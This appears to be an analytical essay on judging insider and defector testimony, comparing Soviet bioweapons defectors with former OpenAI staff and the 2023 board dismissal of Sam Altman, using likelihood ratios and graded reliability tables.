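In April and May 1979 anthrax killed at least 68 people in Sverdlovsk, a Soviet city with a secret military laboratory called Compound 19. *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001) traces the first public reports to a Russian-language newspaper in Frankfurt, which gave few details and estimated the deaths in the thousands. American analysts then re-examined satellite images and intercepted messages from that spring and found roadblocks, decontamination trucks and a visit by the Soviet defence minister. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat.

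The State Department's *Intelligence Community Assessment of Disease Outbreak in Sverdlovsk*, a declassified document from March 1980, gives the agencies' joint view. They attributed the outbreak to an accident at the laboratory, judged that it had released more anthrax than peaceful research would need, and saw a "high probability" that the weapons programme there was still active. The State Department agreed that the accident involved weapons stocks but dissented on whether the programme was still active, because it thought the evidence of current production was inadequate.

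The CIA asked Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist and long-time advocate of banning biological weapons, to review the evidence. The agency's analysts believed that people had first inhaled anthrax and that others had later eaten meat from infected cattle, because deaths continued for nearly two months. Meselson found no evidence of the intestinal form of the disease, which made him doubt the sources, who were mostly passing on what Soviet doctors had said. An American professor living in Sverdlovsk at the time had noticed nothing unusual. The United States was also accusing Soviet allies of using a poison called "yellow rain" in Southeast Asia, which later proved unfounded.

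These were good reasons for caution in 1980, but Meselson's later position was weaker. In 1988 he arranged for Soviet scientists to present their case in the United States and called the meat explanation "completely plausible", and in 1989 he told a Senate hearing that the evidence supported it. By then he was relying on autopsy data from a government that would not let investigators into the city. He was apparently less sceptical of this official data, which contradicted the accusation, than he had been of second-hand reports that supported it.

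Christopher Davis, who served on Britain's Defence Intelligence Staff and questioned Pasechnik, recalled in Frontline's *Dr. Christopher Davis* that by the mid-to-late 1980s his colleagues already firmly believed that the Soviets had a large secret programme, and that academics criticised them for it. He said they knew "quite a lot of the bones" but little about the weapons themselves.

Pasechnik's report would have moved the two groups by different amounts. Suppose an intelligence officer thought there was a 70% chance that the programme existed, an academic thought there was a 20% chance, and both gave the report the likelihood ratio of 8 used earlier for a good witness. The officer would rise to 95% and the academic only to 67%, so they could still disagree even if they both trusted Pasechnik.

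### Inspections and an admission

Pasechnik defected in late October 1989. British and American officials questioned him for months and did not immediately make his story public. According to Zilinskas, a British newspaper identified him only in 1994. The two governments confronted Moscow privately in the spring of 1990. Leitenberg counts as many as fifteen occasions between May 1990 and July 1991 when Western leaders and officials pressed the Soviet leadership to end the programme. President Gorbachev repeatedly denied that it existed. Politburo papers that researchers obtained years later prove that he knew about it.

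In January 1991 a joint team including Davis visited four Biopreparat sites in two weeks: one in Leningrad, two south of Moscow and one at Koltsovo in Siberia. The hosts had prepared cover stories and cleaned everything. They used up time with long speeches and allowed no video. At Obolensk, near Moscow, they said the light in a dark steel chamber did not work. When a colleague handed Davis a torch, a Soviet official seized his hand and would not let go. Davis thought explosive tests had caused the heavy dents in the inner door, but the hosts said workmen had hammered it because it did not fit.

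The visits supported Pasechnik's account without proving it. Davis acknowledged that scientists could always describe research on a dangerous virus as curiosity or defence. He also found the sites "ominous", but that is weak evidence because he arrived expecting to find weapons work. The dents are better evidence, because anyone in the room could see them and a civilian laboratory would have had little reason for them.

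Alibek joined the Soviet return visit to the United States in December 1991. In a late-1990s Frontline interview, *Dr. Kanatjan Alibekov*, he said that General Yevstigneyev, whose military directorate had helped form the group, had threatened to fire subordinates who found no evidence of an American programme. Alibek reported that there was none. He resigned his commission within two weeks and had left all his posts by February 1992.

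Pasechnik and Alibek defected to different countries three years apart, which made it less likely that they had invented a story together, but their accounts were not fully independent. They had worked for the same organisation and heard the same rumours and briefings. Alibek's questioners already knew Pasechnik's version and could have led him towards it, much as the CIA let Golitsyn shape the questions put to Nosenko. Pasechnik and Alibek's agreement on the purpose of Biopreparat's institutes is still strong evidence, because each had seen the work himself, but agreement on the army's plans would have been much weaker evidence.

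Boris Yeltsin, the new Russian president, provided a better check. In February 1992 he privately told President Bush that the American accusations were right, and in May he said so publicly. The admission embarrassed his country, and he had little to gain by inventing it. His account of his own role deserves more caution because it flattered him. He had been the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk in 1979, and he said that the military had deceived him and that he had outwitted them. He also promised to dismiss the officials who had run the programme, but Leitenberg found that they kept their jobs.

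### How scientists settled the question

Yeltsin's government let Meselson take a team to Sverdlovsk in June 1992 and again in August 1993. *New Evidence on the 1979 Soviet Anthrax Epidemic* (Meselson, 1993) reported that tissue kept by pathologists there showed the victims had inhaled the bacteria. His team then interviewed families, plotted where the victims had lived and worked, and compared the map with wind records. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994), published in *Science*, showed that anthrax escaping from the military laboratory had caused the outbreak. Most victims had been in a narrow zone running downwind from the laboratory, and livestock had died further along the same line.

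The paper is stronger evidence than either defector's word because its data came from families, tissue and weather records. It also required Meselson to abandon a view he had defended before the Senate. The intelligence agencies had been right about the accident but wrong that infected meat caused some of the deaths. Research from the 1950s, rediscovered during the investigation, had shown that people could fall ill weeks after inhaling the bacteria, so the accident alone could explain the long series of deaths. Meselson had noticed a real flaw in the American account but drew the wrong conclusion from it.

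The amount of anthrax that escaped remained in dispute. Meselson's team estimated between a few milligrams and a gram, which left open the possibility of defensive research, while American analysts argued that it was pounds. Alibek told Frontline that it was no more than 100 grams. He also said that Compound 19 produced anthrax on an industrial scale, which supported the American view of the site.

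Alibek had no first-hand knowledge of the 1979 anthrax leak. His account came from colleagues, according to The National Interest's *In 1979, the Soviet Union Covered Up a Bio 'Chernobyl'*, so he was repeating other people's estimates of how much anthrax escaped. That is a stronger reason for caution than his date for the leak, 30 March, which most sources put in early April. The date is a poor reason to doubt him, since Zilinskas places Pasechnik's defection in March 1989, about seven months too early, and nobody concludes that Zilinskas is dishonest.

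Official denials continued. In 1998 Yevstigneyev, by then a lieutenant general, told a newspaper that he had compared three explanations by computer and that sabotage intended to discredit the laboratory had scored highest. He had stayed and risen in the system, which gave him at least as strong a motive to distort the facts as any defector had.

### Claims beyond Alibek's own work

Alibek's testimony about Biopreparat held up well. Yeltsin confirmed that the programme existed, and in 1995 an American team visited the vast plant at Stepnogorsk, Kazakhstan, where the Soviet Union had moved anthrax production after the Sverdlovsk accident. Alibek had worked on the anthrax produced there, so he had both the access and the expertise to testify about it.

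Many of Alibek's best-known claims were about the Ministry of Defence. He told Frontline that its sites had stored about 20 tons of plague and 20 tons of smallpox. As deputy head of a partner organisation he may well have known such figures, but no outsider has been able to inspect the sites. When asked which American cities the Soviet Union had targeted, he said "we can assume" New York, Los Angeles and Chicago. That was an inference, and many of the scientists Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed thought the target was China.

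Alibek's memoir, *Biohazard* (1999), written with Stephen Handelman, described preparations to put biological agents on long-range missiles. Leitenberg found no evidence that the Soviet Union possessed such a warhead, but this only slightly lowers the probability that one existed. The 2012 history he co-wrote drew more on interviews than on declassified records, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, and most of the people interviewed lacked the clearance to know about such a warhead. Carus (2014), in *Book Review*, notes that the history could describe only two weapons in any detail and finds it hard to believe that so large a programme produced so little.

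The claim that Soviet scientists had combined smallpox with another virus has even less support. When an interviewer asked Davis for evidence, he replied that every weapons programme has people working at the edge of what is possible. That makes the claim plausible, but the same argument would apply to a combination nobody had tried.

### Access that goes out of date

Alibek stopped seeing secret documents in early 1992, and Yeltsin banned the programme that spring. In the late 1990s Alibek said that Russia's closed military laboratories were still doing this work, but a moment later he said that nobody could tell what Russia was capable of until outsiders had seen inside them. The second statement more accurately described what he knew.

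Other people knew little more than Alibek. British and American experts visited five Russian sites between November 1992 and January 1994, all non-military, according to Hansard (1994). Leitenberg wrote in 2014 that the three main military laboratories remained closed to outsiders and that nobody could know what they did. Zilinskas believes that parts of the offensive programme continue. Alibek may therefore have been right, but his opinion added little to what an attentive outsider could work out.

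Invented figures can illustrate how much weaker Alibek's word could have become as evidence. Suppose that in 1991 there was a 90% chance he would say the programme was active if it was, and a 5% chance he would say so if it was not. His statement would have a likelihood ratio of 18 and would raise a 50% probability that the programme was active to 95%. By the late 1990s he could no longer observe the laboratories and strongly distrusted the generals who ran them, so the chance of his saying the same thing even if the work had stopped might have risen to 60%. If the 90% figure stayed the same, the ratio would be 1.5, and his statement would raise a 50% probability only to 60%.

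Some of an insider's knowledge goes out of date faster than the rest. Alibek's understanding of how long Russia would need to restart production was still useful years later, because the technology and many of the buildings had not changed, but the laboratories' work could change in a week. Similarly, a former AI researcher's account of how a company handled a particular safety test remains good evidence, but knowledge of the company's best unreleased model may be obsolete within months. Articles should therefore give the date a source left as well as their old job title.

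### A commercial interest acquired after leaving

Both scientists went into business. Pasechnik worked for ten years at a government research centre at Porton Down and then founded Regma Biotechnologies to develop alternatives to antibiotics, starting with a treatment for tuberculosis, according to The Guardian's *Obituary* (2001). Such a company might benefit from public fear of infectious disease, but he had told his story to British intelligence a decade before founding it, so this business interest has no bearing on his original testimony.

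Alibek's testimony is harder to weigh. In July 2007, David Willman reported in a *Los Angeles Times* investigation, "Selling the threat of bioterrorism", that Alibek had profited from the danger he warned about, winning about $28 million in federal grants and contracts for himself or for organisations that employed him. Alibek had also lent his name to a pill that sellers marketed online as support for the immune system. He defended his work to the newspaper.

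The investigation does not show that Alibek was lying. Somebody who sincerely feared a biological attack might well develop treatments and ask the government to pay for them. He was already calling for a national programme of medical defence in the late 1990s, which is as consistent with a long-held belief as with a search for funding. But his financial stake made him more likely to sound an alarm even if there was little danger, so his later warnings need support from someone without such a stake.

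The best guide to Alibek's claims is when he made them. He told American officials about Biopreparat after he arrived in 1992 and before he received the grants, so the grants cannot have influenced that account. He probably had some self-interest even then, since a defector wants his hosts to find him valuable, but outside evidence has since confirmed the core of what he told them.

Statements that would have hurt Alibek's business deserve extra weight. He told Frontline that he believed Russia had destroyed its stockpile in the late 1980s and that he doubted its government would sell the technology. He also said that unemployed scientists might sell their knowledge and that he strongly believed some Asian and Arab countries were copying the Soviet programme, but he had no inside access to those countries. Leitenberg concluded that virtually no proliferation from the Soviet programme had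 taken place. The US government counted 13 countries with biological weapons programmes in 2001 but later removed Iraq, Libya and Cuba from its list.

### The grades

| Claim | Grade at the time | Grade now |
|---|---|---|
| Pasechnik: Biopreparat's institutes are developing weapons | B2 | B1 |
| Pasechnik: Ovchinnikov's memorandum urged the expansion | C3 | C3 |
| Alibek: Biopreparat, including the plants he ran, made weapons | B2 | B1 |
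| Alibek: anthrax escaped from Compound 19 | C2 | C1 |
| Alibek: the military stored tons of smallpox and plague | C3 | C3 |
| Alibek: the Soviet Union prepared biological warheads for long-range missiles | C3 | C4 |
| Alibek, late 1990s: Russia is still doing offensive work | D6 | D6 |
| Alibek, late 1990s: other countries are copying the Soviet programme | D3 | D4 |

Alibek's letter grade ranges from B to D, although there is no good evidence that he became less honest. He gets a B for work he supervised and a C for what he learned from military colleagues. He gets a D where he no longer had any current access, and his commercial interest is a further reason for that grade on warnings he gave after he began winning government contracts. A newspaper that introduced him in 2007 only as the former deputy head of the Soviet programme would have encouraged its readers to give all these claims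 a B.

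## The OpenAI departures of 2024: claims that could be checked

Unlike Vladimir Pasechnik and Ken Alibek, who could tell their new hosts whatever they liked, people who quit OpenAI usually could not speak freely, because the company asked them when they left to promise never to criticise it. In the spring of 2024 several of its safety researchers resigned, and at first most of them gave few reasons. Over the next few months some made claims specific enough for journalists to investigate and for companies to admit or deny. The claims concerned the exit contracts, a chatbot test in India, the computing power available for safety research and the protection of OpenAI's models from theft.

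### The threat to equity

Daniel Kokotajlo spent two years at OpenAI, working on governance and on forecasts of AI progress, and resigned in April 2024. The AI Whistleblowing Initiative, which campaigns for insiders who speak out, describes what followed in its case study *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*. On 11 May he confirmed on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, that he had refused to sign OpenAI's non-disparagement agreement, a promise not to criticise the company. He said the equity he had given up was about 85% of his family's net worth. He wrote that he wanted to stay free to criticise OpenAI but was not yet sure what he would want to say.

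Six days later, the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t* (2024) that she had seen the agreement. It barred departing employees from criticising OpenAI for the rest of their lives and from admitting that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign or broke the terms could lose all their vested equity, the shares they had already earned. At a start-up, these can be worth far more than the salary.

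After the article appeared, OpenAI said it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign. When Piper asked whether this was a change of policy, a spokesperson replied, "This statement reflects reality." Piper had reported that OpenAI threatened to cancel equity, which could be true even if it never carried out the threat, so the denial gave readers little reason to doubt her. The next day Sam Altman, the chief executive, admitted that the exit papers had contained a provision about cancelling equity. He apologised and said he had not known about it.

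On 22 May Vox published some of the documents behind its reporting. One was a letter, signed by chief strategy officer Jason Kwon, that gave departing employees 60 days to sign a release if they wanted to keep their equity. The papers that set up the holding company for staff equity gave OpenAI wide powers to cancel departing employees' shares or stop them selling. Altman signed those papers in April 2023, and all three signatures on the signature page were his.

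The documents also showed how OpenAI pressured departing employees. Two of them had seven days to accept long and complicated contracts. When one employee asked for two more weeks, a company representative wrote that "if you don't sign, it could impact your equity". Another refused to sign and hired a lawyer, and OpenAI then told him he could not take part in future share sales. Such sales are often the only way to turn a private company's shares into cash, so OpenAI could have made his equity almost worthless to him without cancelling it.

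OpenAI then told Vox that it would remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and release former employees from existing ones, unless the clause was mutual. Less than two weeks after Kokotajlo's comment, the company had confirmed his main claim.

He was prepared to lose all his vested equity, which he later told the *New York Times* was worth roughly US$1.7 million, and this made his claim more credible from the start. Few people would give up that much to invent a story about a contract that their former colleagues had also seen. But the sacrifice is better evidence of his sincerity than of his judgement, and it doesn't make his predictions about AI any more likely to come true.

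Altman's signature proves that he approved the papers but not that he knew about the clause, since executives often sign long documents that lawyers have prepared. Kwon told employees that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month earlier, so at least some managers knew before the story broke. Fortune (2025) reported in April on a court declaration by Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher, supporting Elon Musk's side in his lawsuit against the company. Markov, who by then worked at Anthropic, a direct competitor, accused Altman of lying to employees about how much he knew and how involved he was. Unless Markov had seen Altman discuss the clause, he was inferring what Altman knew from the same kind of evidence as everyone else.

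### What an exit agreement does to silence

The contracts also made it harder to learn anything from the silence of people who left. Suppose half of insiders would speak up about a real fault, and 5% would allege one when there was none. The likelihood ratio of one person's silence, comparing a real fault with no fault, is then 50 / 95, or about 0.53. If an agreement cuts both rates of speaking up tenfold, to 5% and 0.5%, the ratio becomes 95 / 99.5, or about 0.95.

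The difference becomes much larger when many people leave quietly. The table assumes that each person decides independently whether to speak.

| Starting from a 20% suspicion | One silent leaver | Ten silent leavers |
|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 12% | Less than 0.1% |
| Agreement that cuts both rates tenfold | 19% | 14% |

Colleagues influence one another, so silence from ten of them is weaker evidence than silence from ten independent witnesses, even without a contract. But the secrecy clause led outsiders to use the wrong row of the table. Before May 2024, someone who didn't know about the agreements could reasonably have thought that if anything were badly wrong at OpenAI, one of the many people who had left would have mentioned it. This reasoning was unsafe because of the agreements, which the company had hidden.

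Praise is also hard to interpret. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, resigned in May with a message saying he was confident that the company would build safe and beneficial AI. He may well have meant it, but outsiders could not tell whether he had signed an agreement not to criticise the company, which would still have allowed him to praise it.

An agreement does not weaken the evidence when somebody speaks anyway. In the example, the likelihood ratio for an accusation is 10 both without the agreement (50% / 5%) and with it (5% / 0.5%). In practice the agreement probably raises the ratio, because a person with a grievance and no facts has more reason to take the money. If it cut false accusations to 0.25%, the ratio would be 20.

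AIWI cites an estimate on LessWrong that more than 500 people may have signed. Only five have said publicly that OpenAI released them. That is weak evidence that the company broke its promise to the others, because most people who are released have no reason to announce it.

### The Bing test in India

Kokotajlo's most specific allegation about safety appeared in June 2024, in a *New York Times* article by Kevin Roose that the NZ Herald republished. In 2022 Microsoft, OpenAI's main partner, had quietly tested a new version of its Bing search engine in India. Some OpenAI employees believed that it contained GPT-4, then unreleased. Kokotajlo said he was told that Microsoft had not obtained approval from the deployment safety board, a joint body meant to review new models for major risks before release. The board later learned of the tests from reports that Bing was behaving strangely towards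 users but, according to Kokotajlo, did nothing to stop Microsoft from releasing the system more widely.

Kokotajlo's claims about Microsoft were mostly hearsay. He worked on governance at OpenAI, where people would naturally discuss a safety board, but he had not worked at Microsoft and was repeating what others had told him. He was also an organiser of a campaign for whistleblower protection that began the same day, and his account helped the campaign's case.

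Frank Shaw, a Microsoft spokesperson, denied this, saying the Indian tests had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. He said Microsoft first released technology based on GPT-4 in early 2023, after a predecessor of the safety board had approved it.

The public evidence could not settle the matter. In February 2023 Microsoft had told Semafor that it began testing a chat feature in India in late 2020, using "earlier models", which fitted Shaw's account. Fortune (2023) had found that a user in India named Gupta complained on a Microsoft forum in November 2022 about a chatbot that called him "either delusional or paranoid". The complaint confirmed that a chatbot was behaving oddly in India, but a user could not tell which model produced the replies. Microsoft had also written that the two companies set up the board's processes in 2021 and had used them to review GPT-4. It gave no date for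 that review, which could have come before or after the Indian tests.

A reader in June 2024 could only weigh one account against the other. In the earlier table, a good witness's report passed on by someone else had a likelihood ratio of 5.4, enough to raise a 20% suspicion to 57%. If a company would issue a denial as specific as Shaw's 90% of the time when the story was false and 30% of the time when it was true, the denial would have a ratio of one third and lower the suspicion to 31%. A vaguer statement, which a company might issue 95% of the time when the story was false and 70% of the time when it was true, would lower it only to about 50%.

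Microsoft later confirmed that it had tested GPT-4 on Bing in India, according to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* (2026). The Indian news site summarised a *New Yorker* investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, who conducted more than 100 interviews and obtained internal documents. They reported that the test bypassed the joint safety board and that Microsoft went ahead against OpenAI's advice. Jacob Hilton, another former OpenAI researcher, told them the incident was "kind of completely ignored".

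The admission settles which model Microsoft used. The evidence for the missing approval is the *New Yorker*'s reporting, which is good evidence because it included documents. The claim that the board did nothing has the least support. Hilton and Kokotajlo were colleagues who had signed the same open letter, and they may have heard the story from the same people. It is also unclear who at OpenAI knew about the test in advance, since Madhyamam reports both that OpenAI advised against it and that OpenAI's leaders didn't know.

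Shaw's denial was wrong, but he may not have lied. Spokespeople usually repeat what colleagues have told them, so corporate denials are often hearsay as well. Readers should ask who at the company checked the facts and which records they looked at.

### Computing power for safety research

Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's Superalignment team with Sutskever, resigned the same week. The team's job was to work out how to control AI systems more capable than people. OpenAI had announced the team in July 2023 and promised it "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Compute here means the specialised chips that train and run AI models.

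Goldman and Kahn (2024) reported in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* that Leike explained his resignation in a series of posts on 17 May. He complained that safety had taken second place to products, and wrote that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that its research was getting harder to do.

Leike knew his own team well, including what its experiments required. His broader complaint about the company's safety culture is an interpretation, and he did not see other teams' work directly. He also had an ordinary reason to complain, since leaders of research teams nearly always want more chips. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, thanked him publicly and described their approach to safety, but the published parts of their reply did not address the shortage of chips.

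Four days later Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, supported Leike's account, citing about half a dozen anonymous sources. They told him the team received far less than 20% in the quarterly budget and that managers routinely refused its requests for extra chips between budgets. Bob McGrew, a vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and others, including chief technology officer Mira Murati, took part in the decisions. OpenAI, McGrew and Murati did not respond to Kahn.

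The sources disagreed about why the team was short of chips. Most said the shortage worsened after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to dismiss Altman and Altman returned within days. One said it had existed from the start, in which case retaliation against Sutskever cannot explain all of it. But they agreed that the shortage existed, and their disagreement about its cause makes it less likely that they coordinated their stories.

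It is harder to show that OpenAI broke its promise. One source told Kahn that nobody had defined how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant equal shares over four years or very little until the fourth. If OpenAI had spread it evenly, the team should have received about 5% of the promised base each year, or roughly 4% by May 2024. So the team might have been on schedule without ever coming near 20%. Nobody has published the team's actual share, or how often OpenAI refused similar requests from other teams, which would show whether it treated this team unusually badly.

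After Leike resigned, OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 people and moved its members to other groups. The four-year deadline had not passed, but the question became partly irrelevant because the team that was supposed to use the chips no longer existed.

In August, Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that only about 16 of some 30 people who had worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can) were still at OpenAI. He had left four months earlier, so he must have learned some of this from others. Still, a headcount is easier to check than a claim about culture, because a journalist can list the names and ask each person where they work.

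### Security at OpenAI

William Saunders, an engineer who left OpenAI in February 2024 after three years there, testified to a Senate subcommittee on 17 September. He wrote in *Written Testimony of William Saunders* (2024) that there had been long periods when weaknesses in OpenAI's systems would have let him "or hundreds of other engineers" bypass its access controls and steal its most advanced models, including GPT-4.

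This is a claim about the past from someone who used the systems himself, and security staff could have checked it against their records. He made it in testimony to Congress, where knowingly lying is a crime. But he did not say in his written statement how he knew about the weaknesses, when they existed or whether OpenAI had since fixed them. He also wanted Congress to regulate AI companies, and a story about theft by foreign governments was likely to interest senators.

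Other evidence partly supports Saunders's claim that hundreds of employees could have taken GPT-4. In July 2024 the *New York Times* reported that a hacker had entered OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023 and copied details of its technology from staff discussions, but had not reached the systems that held the models. The breach makes poor security more plausible, but it doesn't confirm the claim, because an outsider reading messages and an engineer copying a model exploit different weaknesses. Nobody outside the company seems to have confirmed it.

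His complaint that OpenAI had "repeatedly prioritized deployment over rigor" has better support. The Sun Journal reported that testers squeezed the safety evaluations of GPT-4o, released in May 2024, into a single week despite employees' complaints. The same employees had expected the model to pass, so the episode is stronger evidence that OpenAI rushed the testing than that the model was dangerous.

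Saunders also told the senators that OpenAI's newest system, o1, could help experts plan to reproduce a known biological threat. OpenAI had announced o1 a few days earlier, seven months after he left. His years at the company helped him understand the announcement, but he was not testifying about o1 as an insider.

### The grades

| Claim | Grade at the time | Grade now |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo: leavers risked their equity unless they signed | B2 | B1 |
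| Markov: Altman lied about what he knew of the practice | C3 | C3 |
| Kokotajlo: the Indian Bing tests used GPT-4 | C3 | C1 |
| Kokotajlo: the safety board had not approved them | C3 | C2 |
| Kokotajlo: the board did nothing afterwards | C3 | C3 |
| Leike: his team struggled for computing power | B2 | B2 |
| Kahn's sources: OpenAI did not keep its 20% promise | C3 | C3 |
| Saunders: hundreds of engineers could have stolen GPT-4 | B3 | B3 |

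Kokotajlo's testimony gets a B on the contract he had refused to sign and a C on what colleagues told him about Microsoft. Several people supported Leike's claim, but it stays at 2 because they were anonymous and outsiders can't tell how many of them had worked together.

### The Right to Warn letter

On 4 June 2024, the day of the *New York Times* article, 13 people published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven were current or former employees of OpenAI and two of Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory. Six signed anonymously. The signatories argued that AI companies know a great deal about the risks of their systems but have only weak duties to tell governments. They said that confidentiality agreements stopped staff from disclosing the risks themselves, and that whistleblower laws mostly covered illegal conduct, while many of the risks came from conduct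 that was not yet illegal.

They asked companies not to punish criticism about risks, to support open criticism, and to set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent body. They also asked companies not to retaliate against people who disclosed confidential information about risks after other channels had failed. They accepted in return that staff should first use an adequate internal process if one existed.

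Critics complained that the letter lacked evidence. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* (2024) predicted that readers looking for dramatic allegations would be disappointed, and noted that Kokotajlo's only specific complaint in the *Times* was the Bing story, which Microsoft denied. It called such letters opaque and found little in them about what safe development would involve. But it acknowledged that the signatories' contracts might explain why the charges felt so thin.

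That explanation is stronger than it may seem, because OpenAI had released people only from the promise not to criticise it. Employees make a separate promise of confidentiality when they join, and Kokotajlo had pointed out in May that he was still bound by it. A former employee could now call the company reckless but might be sued for describing the test result that persuaded him. Outsiders should therefore expect vague criticism from someone in that position.

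Readers should expect a letter without details from an insider who knows something specific but can't disclose it, and also from one who knows nothing specific. The missing details and the alarming tone are therefore not evidence either way. Platformer was right that the letter gave the public little reason to change its mind about OpenAI's conduct. The letter's signers were asking for permission to testify, and readers can judge that request by the contracts Vox had published, without trusting the signers.

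Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* reported that three leading AI researchers, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, had endorsed the letter. Their support showed that experts took the risks seriously, but it did not corroborate anything about OpenAI, because none of them worked there. Access also varied among the signatories. Daniel Ziegler had left OpenAI in 2021, before ChatGPT, so he could say little first-hand about the company in 2024. He and Saunders now work at Anthropic, which gives them a commercial interest in what they say about OpenAI in future, but Saunders did not yet have that interest when they spoke in 2024.

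In July 2024 OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission that the company's agreements illegally discouraged staff from warning regulators. OpenAI said it had never barred such reports. AIWI found no public record of what the Commission did with the complaint.

### Exit terms and whistleblowing policies since 2024

OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns in October 2024 and expanded it in January 2026. The company forbids retaliation, runs an anonymous hotline and states that employees may report to government agencies. In late 2025 Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* criticised the policy for lacking detail and for sending complaints through the legal team, which also has to defend the company. AIWI adds that the protection against retaliation may be voluntary and not legally binding.

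The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, grades companies on whether they have clearly stated that their contracts cannot stop staff from reporting safety concerns. The table combines the institute's January 2026 index scores, as AIWI reports them, with what is known of each company's terms.

| Company | Score out of 10 | Exit terms and policy |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 10 | Began removing non-disparagement terms from standard severance agreements in June 2024 and promised not to enforce old ones; had shared details of its whistleblowing policy and committed to publishing it |
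| OpenAI | 7 | Dropped non-disparagement clauses from standard exit papers in May 2024; has published its full whistleblowing policy |
| Google | 7 | Had not published its full policy |
| Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba | 0 | Had made no public commitment that covers safety reports |

Companies can still use restrictive contract terms to limit what former employees say. Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of public policy at Facebook, wrote *Careless People*, a book critical of the company, and Meta enforced a clause in her contract that barred her from promoting the book. On stage in London in late 2025, she mimed sealing her lips whenever the conversation approached Facebook.

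OpenAI's exception for mutual agreements probably leaves some of the people who know the most still bound, because a company is most likely to promise not to criticise a departing employee who is senior enough to negotiate. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, add that OpenAI's promise did not change the law that had allowed it to offer such contracts, though California has since passed some protections and Congress has considered more.

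People still inside the companies mostly speak anonymously. AIWI's *What Happens When AI Insiders Speak Up?* counts 16 cases between March 2025 and February 2026 in which insiders anonymously raised concerns through journalists. In one of them, OpenAI's security team had built a version of ChatGPT that could search internal messages, email and documents. The team compared news stories based on leaks with these records to identify employees who had seen the information. Staff who know about such a tool will be more hesitant to call a reporter, even if the company has a hotline, so their silence is still poor evidence that all is well.

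## The dismissal of Sam Altman: board members' claims and sworn testimony

Few insiders at AI companies have had to repeat their claims under oath. The people who dismissed Sam Altman as OpenAI's chief executive in November 2023 had to testify because Elon Musk later sued the company, and lawyers on both sides questioned them. Their answers showed that most of the written evidence against Altman came from one colleague, and that the director who compiled it had not checked it with the people it concerned.

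### The board's statement

OpenAI (2023) announced on 17 November that a "deliberative review process" had led the board to conclude that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". The announcement gave no examples. It named Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, as interim chief executive, but did not mention that she had supplied evidence against him.

Four directors remained: Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist; Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. They had good access, since they knew what Altman had told them. But "not consistently candid" is an interpretation, and without the facts behind it an outsider could not reasonably rate the claim higher than B3.

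According to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026), a Chinese report based on Bloomberg's coverage, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to resign and follow Altman to Microsoft. He returned within five days, with a reconstituted board. The employees' letter was strong evidence that they wanted him back but weak evidence about his candour, because few of them could have known what he told the directors. Many also held shares that would have lost value if the company had collapsed.

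### The WilmerHale review and Toner's interview

A committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the firm interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. It concluded that a breakdown of trust led to the dismissal, not concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. It also found that the previous directors had acted within their discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". They had moved on a shortened timetable, without a full inquiry and without letting Altman respond, which is hard to reconcile with a "deliberative review process".

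In May 2024, Toner said on the podcast *The TED AI Show* that Altman had withheld information from the board for years and had sometimes lied to it. By her account, the board learned about ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. Altman also did not tell the directors that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, the company's venture capital fund, and he gave them inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety processes, she said. After she co-wrote a paper that he disliked, she said, he lied to other directors to try to get her off the board. She said two executives then told the board about their own experiences with Altman in October 2023 and sent screenshots.

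Bret Taylor, the new chairman, replied that he was disappointed Toner was still revisiting the matter, and repeated WilmerHale's finding about safety. He did not address whether Altman had told the directors about ChatGPT or the fund. Taylor joined the board after the dismissal, so he knew about the earlier events only from the review and colleagues. Altman said publicly that he significantly disagreed with Toner's recollection.

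OpenAI had already acknowledged that the fund was in Altman's name and called the arrangement temporary, but this did not confirm Toner's claim that he had concealed his ownership. Her claim about ChatGPT needs a qualification, because Altman, Sutskever and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, were also on the board when it was released and knew about it. She can only have meant the outside directors, and she could speak with certainty only for herself.

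### Where Sutskever's allegations came from

Lawyers for Musk, OpenAI and Microsoft questioned Sutskever on 1 October 2025. In the extracts published as *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, he says he wrote a 52-page memo after one or more of the independent directors, most likely D'Angelo, asked him for screenshots. In it, he accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. Sutskever had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year and thought the board should dismiss him.

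Sutskever sent the memo only to D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner, in a disappearing email, because he feared a leak. He kept it from Altman because he thought that if Altman learned of the discussions, he "would just find a way to make them disappear". Most or all of the screenshots in the memo came from Murati.

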